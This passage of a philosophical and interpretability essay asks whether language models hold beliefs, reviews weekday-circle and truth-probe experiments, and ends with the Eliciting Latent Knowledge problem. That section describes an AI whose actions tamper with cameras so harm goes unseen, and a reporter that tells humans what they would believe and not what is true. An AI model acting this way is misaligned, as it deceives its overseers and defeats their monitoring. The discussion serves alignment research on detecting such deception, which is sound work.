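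Suppose the model uses the count of 46 characters in a line only to decide where to break the line. Whether it judges that the line has 46 characters depends on how we define "judgement". If a judgement must be available for many purposes, the count becomes one only when the question calls for it. If a state only has to carry content and guide behaviour accordingly, the count was a judgement all along, but so were many states in much simpler systems.

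### Whether a language model's behaviour is stable enough for belief

In the 2026 version of *Does ChatGPT have a mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that nearly every theory of belief requires some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. They consider the evidence for representations strong, and think that states inside language models meet the main conditions of several rival theories of representation, including those based on information, structure and evolved function.

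They are much less certain about dispositions. On Davidson's and Dennett's view, which they call interpretationism, belief is mainly a matter of dispositions. On Fodor's view, an internal state counts as a belief only if it plays the right role in producing behaviour. A small change in the wording of a question can change a model's behaviour considerably, which is a problem on both views. It is hard to call a state a belief if it guides behaviour in one conversation and not in the next.

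Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two responses for someone who thinks language models have beliefs. Each conversation may create a separate agent, such as one that wants to win at chess and another that wants to write poetry. This would explain the skill models show within a conversation, but it would make their beliefs very short-lived. Alternatively, a model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and what it says varies because it doesn't always say what it believes. It would then be hard to tell the model's beliefs from its goals by behaviour alone, as with the agent that inspected the wiring. An investigator would need an independent measure of what the model believes, which truth probes were supposed to provide.

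Agents that write software provide some evidence that language models have stable dispositions. They divide a task into parts, run tests and change their plans when something fails. But their goals come from the user's instructions, and many start each session without memory of earlier ones. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that it is still an open question whether language models have the dispositions that belief requires.

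The experiments with implanted facts suggest that whether a state counts as a belief may depend on its content. The plausible false facts guided answers to many kinds of question and survived direct challenges, so instability is a weak objection to calling them beliefs, though it is a much stronger objection for the inverse cube law.

### Truth, or what a speaker would say

Even a stable direction that separates true from false statements might track something other than truth. Herrmann and Levinstein mention that it might track what most people in Western countries believe. Checking for coherence could in principle reveal this, because a state that tracked majority belief would sometimes be incoherent. Suppose that one of three people believes both A and B, another believes only A, and the third believes only B. Most of them believe A and most believe B, but most don't believe "A and B".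 Such cases won't arise, however, in a test that uses only facts on which nearly everyone agrees.

The direction might track what a text would assert, or what the speaker in a conversation would say, and this is harder to rule out. Representing this would help a model predict text, which is what pre-training rewards. The prompting results fit this reading well. A persuasive prompt reversed the ordinary truth probes' classifications, and the model then often dropped the claim when challenged. The prompt may have briefly changed the model's judgement, but it seems at least as likely that the probes were detecting what the model would say given its instructions.

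Training on synthetic documents doesn't settle which reading is right, because 40,000 texts stating that cakes bake at 450°F also change what a text about cakes is likely to say. The smart oven example is better evidence, since a program that sets the temperature to 450°F contains no statement about cakes. Even if the model were only predicting what a programmer who believed the false fact would write, it would be using that fact to work out what the programmer would do in many unfamiliar situations, and this would be hard to distinguish from the model itself relying on the fact.

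The two readings predict different results when the writer is wrong. Suppose a model is partway through a letter whose writer clearly thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the next word should be the name of the capital. A good text predictor will predict "Sydney". If the truth direction marks "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true at that point, it is probably tracking what the writer believes. If it marks the sentence as false while the model still predicts "Sydney", the model has a record of the fact that is separate from what the writer will say.

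A model could represent both. When Claude played a character other than itself, the Jacobian lens showed that the word "fictional" was active. This suggests that the model represented a difference between the character's statements and its own, though the word might equally have labelled the kind of text it was writing.

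## How to establish what a network's internal state represents

It is hard to test whether a language model accepts a statement or only represents what a speaker would say, partly because nobody can list in advance everything that accepting the statement should affect. The days of the week are a simpler case because everyone agrees on their order. Several research groups have studied how language models represent the days, and they have drawn different conclusions from similar models. Their disagreement makes it easier to see what evidence an investigator needs.

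### Seven days on a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports that language models place the days of the week on a circle in activation space, in calendar order. If the spacing is even, neighbouring days are about 51.4 degrees (360/7) apart. Moving three days forward from Saturday is then a turn of about 154 degrees, which ends at Tuesday.

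If a network represents the days of the week in order around a circle, an investigator can train a yes-or-no probe to tell Tuesday from the other six days, because a straight line can separate any one of the seven points from the rest. But the probe would work just as well if the days were in a random order on the circle, or if each day had its own direction at right angles to all the others. Seven such probes could therefore identify every day without revealing the circle or that Tuesday is next to Wednesday.

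Engels and colleagues found the circle without looking specifically for weekdays. They grouped the units of a sparse autoencoder that had similar directions, then searched for groups whose activations couldn't be split into simpler, independent parts. Of 1,000 groups in the small language model GPT-2, the groups for days, months and years of the twentieth century all ranked in the top 28.

Three models then answered 49 questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. GPT-2 got only 8, about as many as guessing would give, although it has the circle too. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which reviews the idea that networks represent features as directions in activation space, also distinguishes having a feature from using it.

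### What the interventions showed

If a network uses the circle as a model of the week, rotating its state by 51.4 degrees, one seventh of the circle, should change "Tuesday" to "Wednesday". Engels and colleagues tested something close to this in Mistral and Llama. They trained a probe to read the starting day's position on the circle, replaced that position with another day's, and set the rest of the activations for that word to their average. In the early layers, this shifted the models' answers almost as much as replacing all the word's activations with those from a question about the other day. So giving Saturday the position of Sunday tends to change the answer for "three days after Saturday" from Tuesday to Wednesday.

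This is good evidence that the models use the position on the circle to identify the starting day, but not that they turn the circle to get the answer. A network with seven labels and a table of answers would respond the same way, because a turn of 51.4 degrees replaces one label with the next.

The researchers also tried positions that no day occupies, at 100 angles and various distances from the centre. Mistral's answer seemed to depend on the angle. But there are only seven possible answers, so a lookup table that assigned one to each slice of the circle could produce a similar pattern.

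### How one network gets from Saturday to Tuesday

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that a later model, Llama-3.1-8B, does the calculation by adding ordinary numbers and then converting the sum. For "six months after August", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. If it numbers the days from Monday, it would find the day three days after Saturday by adding 3 and 6 to get 9, and turning 9 into Tuesday.

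The best evidence of what an internal state represents comes from moving activations between questions. When researchers took the part of the activations that carried the sum in "6 + 8 =" and put it into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". This worked at least 40 per cent of the time for months, weekdays and hours. They also put the state from "six months after August" into an addition problem. In over 60 per cent of cases the model gave the expected sum, here 14, or that sum plus 100, and it never named a month.

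This experiment separates the two explanations, which swapping days can't do. On a circle of twelve months, 3 and 15 are the same point, since both are March. But states with the sums 3 and 15 produced different numbers when the researchers moved them into addition problems, so the network still represented them differently. The circle for the answer also appeared too late. The network combined the starting month and the number of months at layer 18, but the researchers couldn't reliably find the circle at the end of the question until layers 22 to 25.

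The network's mistakes also fit this account. Among questions covering no more than one full cycle, most mistakes were on those that run past the end of the cycle, such as two months after December. A circle has no end, so it isn't obvious why a network that found answers simply by rotating a circle would do worse on these questions.

The network calculates with circles of 2, 5 and 10, among others, rather than a circle of seven days. It represents the sum as a position on each of these circles at once. A sum of 9 is at 180 degrees on the circle of 2, 288 degrees on the circle of 5 and 324 degrees on the circle of 10. The circles look like parts of a structural model of numbers that the network also uses for calendar questions.

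Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, so Mistral may work differently. Their result is also compatible with the earlier interventions, because the network could use the circle at the word "Saturday" to identify the starting day, even if it then converts that day into a number.

### Whether there is anything between the days

If the model represents the days of the week as a continuous circle, the circle should also have positions between Tuesday and Wednesday. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, averaged the activations for each day at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B and drew a smooth curve through the seven averages. When they moved the activations along this curve, the model's answers passed through the days in order. When they moved the activations in a straight line between two distant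 days, the answers jumped. They concluded that the shape of the representation affects behaviour and isn't just a by-product.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) repeated the movement along the curve at layer 2 of the same model. There the model's behaviour changed in steps, little near each day and rapidly between days. They think the response was smooth at layer 28 because that layer is close to the output, so a mixture of two days' activations there turns fairly directly into a mixture of probabilities for the two words.

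Gupta and colleagues also looked for something that the positions between days might represent. One candidate was the time of day, because Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" moves the state slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found the same kind of movement, but naming a clock time never moved the state more than 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases like "notably dusty" moved the state about as far as clock times did.

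The test of whether the movement mattered used sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", which the model has to complete with an hour. Moving the state halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by about a minute at most. Moving it the same distance in a different direction, one that tracked early and late times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

So the order of the days on the circle is real, but the curve between them probably doesn't represent anything. The network could still have a structural model, just as a railway map can show seven stations in the right order even if no point between two stations means anything. But the finding does rule out some predictions that a drawing of a smooth ring would suggest. The result may be specific to weekdays, which are separate units, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous quantities such as colour for future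 work.

### A procedure for finding out what a state represents

These experiments suggest five steps, each of which guards against a different mistake.

| Step | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|
| Propose a target and a relation | Finding a pattern and reading one's own concepts into it |
| Compare the match with matches to rival targets | Taking a model of numbers or word use for a model of the week |
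| Intervene on the relation, not only on single states | Taking a set of labels for a model |
| Damage the match and predict which answers will suffer | Taking a by-product for the cause of success |
| Test whether the system is committed to the content | Taking something it is only considering for a judgement |

A proposal about what a network's internal state represents has to be specific enough that evidence could show it is false. "The network represents the week" is too vague for that. A more specific proposal is that the network finds the answer by rotating a circle of seven days, and Feucht and colleagues found evidence against this in one model.

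Guest and Martin, in *Are Neurocognitive Representations ‘Small Cakes’?*, explain why investigators can easily fool themselves about what an internal state represents. In some of the brain research they discuss, scientists choose landmarks, find brain activity that correlates with them, and conclude that the brain contains a map of those landmarks. It is often unclear who is supposed to read the map. If only the scientist can, the theory relies on the scientist's own understanding to do what it was meant to explain. The title comes from Fred Dretske's remark that a recipe for a cake can't include a small cake among its ingredients.

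This warning applies to the weekday research. Engels and colleagues trained their circular probe on positions they had calculated from the calendar, and Wurgaft and colleagues themselves drew the curve between the days. The search with the sparse autoencoder is a partial defence because it used no information about weekdays, though the researchers still had to recognise the result. Interventions are a better defence because, after an investigator changes a state, the network produces its next answer without anyone interpreting that state for it.

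The weekday circle has at least one rival target, the statistical patterns of word use in the training text. Wurgaft and colleagues cite research that traces the circle to these patterns, so its match with the calendar could be an artefact of its match with word use. Iwan Williams raised this possibility about colours. Neuroscientists have the same problem with the cells that fire when a rat is in a particular place. According to *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, the activity of these cells also correlates with where the animal intends to go. The paper argues that talk of representation helps scientists model causes and effects in the brain, and that we can understand this role without first deciding what representation is. If so, an investigator can follow these steps before philosophers agree on a definition.

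An investigator who wants to intervene on a relation needs a case where two proposed relations predict different results, as with the sums 3 and 15. She may never find one if she only swaps one day for another.

Removing part of a network is most informative when it causes a distinctive pattern of errors. In Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues found 28 units in one layer that account for most of that layer's contribution to addition. Removing all of them reduced the model's accuracy at addition from 95 to 24 per cent, which shows that they matter but not what they represent. Two of the units track whether the sum is odd or even. In problems whose answer was a month, removing only those two shifted probability from the correct month to its neighbours, as one would expect if the model could no longer tell odd sums from even ones.

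An experiment by Gupta and colleagues shows why commitment needs a separate test. They gave the model sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the sentences became more evenly balanced between two days, the state moved towards the centre of the circle rather than around it. When the balance was even, the state was 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre than when the sentence named one day firmly. The distance from the centre could reflect the model's confidence. It may also be part of what the model represents the sentence as claiming, because the sentence states how often the flight leaves on each day. To distinguish these possibilities, an investigator could use a sentence that the model has good reason to reject, and check whether the model relies on that sentence when answering a different question.

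### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property of the text, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform a task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the pattern to misrepresent the property.

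The weekday circle meets all three criteria in Mistral. A probe can read the starting day from it, changing it changes the answers, and moving Saturday to Sunday's position tended to make the model answer questions about Saturday as if they were about Sunday. GPT-2's circle meets the first criterion but not the second, at least for these questions.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that these criteria make representation relative to a task, which makes claims about what a network represents less general. This loss of generality seems acceptable, because the position on the circle affects which day the model names but hardly affects which hour it predicts, and a description that ignored the task would hide that difference. The paper also rejects the requirement that misrepresentation be possible, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything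 by themselves. Herrmann and Levinstein consider the same requirement redundant for beliefs, presumably because a state that marks statements as true can always mark a false one.

Harding's criteria can't be used to distinguish a judgement from a structural model. A single on-off state for "Tuesday" could meet all of them without being related to the states for other days, as it would have to be in a structural model. The criteria also don't establish whether the system accepts the content as true. That matters a great deal for detecting lies, though it hardly matters when the content is the grammar of a noun.

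### Why a model is not enough to detect a lie

Lying is roughly asserting something one takes to be false, so a lie detector for language models has to establish both what the model asserts and what it takes to be true. A structural model inside the network shows what the network can work out. If a network with an accurate map of a town gives someone bad directions, the map shows that it could have given better ones, but not whether it deceived that person, made a mistake or was playing a character who doesn't know the town.

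Llama-3.1-8B provides a real example of an innocent mismatch between internal state and answer. It often gives the wrong answer to questions like what month is twenty months after October. Feucht and colleagues took its internal state from such failures and moved it into an addition problem, where it produced the correct sum, here 30, in 63 per cent of interventions. The model's mistake was in the last step, converting 30 into June. A detector that compared the internal sum with the answer would wrongly classify this mistake as concealment.

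Finding a structural model can still help an investigator tell whether a network is lying. If the network has no information about the town's streets, its bad directions can't be a lie, so finding a map rules out ignorance as the explanation. To show that the directions are a lie, she also needs evidence of a judgement, such as a state that marks them as false and that the network relies on elsewhere. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) describes a project of this kind, which looks for activation patterns that indicate the truth even when the network's output is false.

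### Translating a model into statements

That project is named after a problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out for the Alignment Research Center in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Suppose engineers train a network to predict what cameras will show, and use it to choose actions whose predicted results look good. Some of these actions might tamper with the cameras, so that everything looks fine while something terrible is happening. The network may have information about what is really happening, and the problem is how to extract it.

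Imagine a network that predicts what a camera watching the town's bridge will show. If someone fixed a photograph of the intact bridge in front of the lens, the picture would stay the same even if the bridge collapsed. The network may still keep track of the bridge, because it also has to predict what the camera will show if the photograph falls off. The engineers train an extra component, called a reporter, to answer the question "Is the bridge standing?" They can train it only on cases where people know the answer, and two different reporters would do equally well on those cases: a *direct translator*, which reports what the network's model implies about the bridge, and a *human simulator*, which reports what a person watching the video would conclude.

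| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge standing, clear view | yes | yes |
| Bridge collapsed, clear view | no | no |
| Bridge collapsed, photograph in front of the lens | no | yes |

If the training cases include only clear views, they can't distinguish the two. If they also include cases with the photograph, labelled by people it fooled, training will reward the wrong one.

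If representations are judgements, the engineers should look for a state that marks "the bridge is standing" as true or false. But they may instead find a state that represents what a viewer would believe, just as someone looking for a truth direction might find a direction for what a speaker would say. Checking for coherence, one of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, wouldn't help much, because a viewer fooled by a good photograph can still have coherent beliefs.

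If representations are structural models, the network may have no single state that means "the bridge is standing". It might represent the bridge as thousands of connected beams, and someone would have to say which arrangements of beams count as "standing". *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes both models as networks of variables linked by probabilities, and says the problem seems especially hard when the two divide up the world very differently. An engineer who searches for any mapping that gets the observations right may find one that translates only the video and fills in the rest as a person would.

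But a structural model also gives the engineers more to test. Suppose they change the network's state for the beams so that the bridge falls in the model. The network should still predict the same picture while the photograph is in place, but its predictions for the traffic, and for the view once the photograph is gone, should change. Changing a state that represents what the viewer believes shouldn't have these effects. The viewer's belief is another candidate for what the state represents, and the engineers can test for it as they would for any other.

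This test works only if we can find the beams, and we may not be able to. Inspecting the reporter has a similar problem. Some proposals would reject a reporter if its workings could easily be adapted to predict other things about people, since that would suggest it was simulating a person. But the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample, a human simulator so scrambled that no one can adapt it to anything else. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating the network's model, even the scrambled simulator could be simpler than an honest translator, and training might favour it.

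*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't require reading the network's states. During training, the developers tell a language model how good its evaluator is, and vary the evaluator from weak to strong. After training, they ask the model for the answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. No such evaluator was used in training, so the method depends on the model extending the pattern correctly, and the developers would still need a way to check that it had.

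Even a perfect translation doesn't show which statements the system is committed to. A system that plans will run its model mostly for actions it won't take, so the engineers need to know which of the translated statements describe the bridge as it is now.
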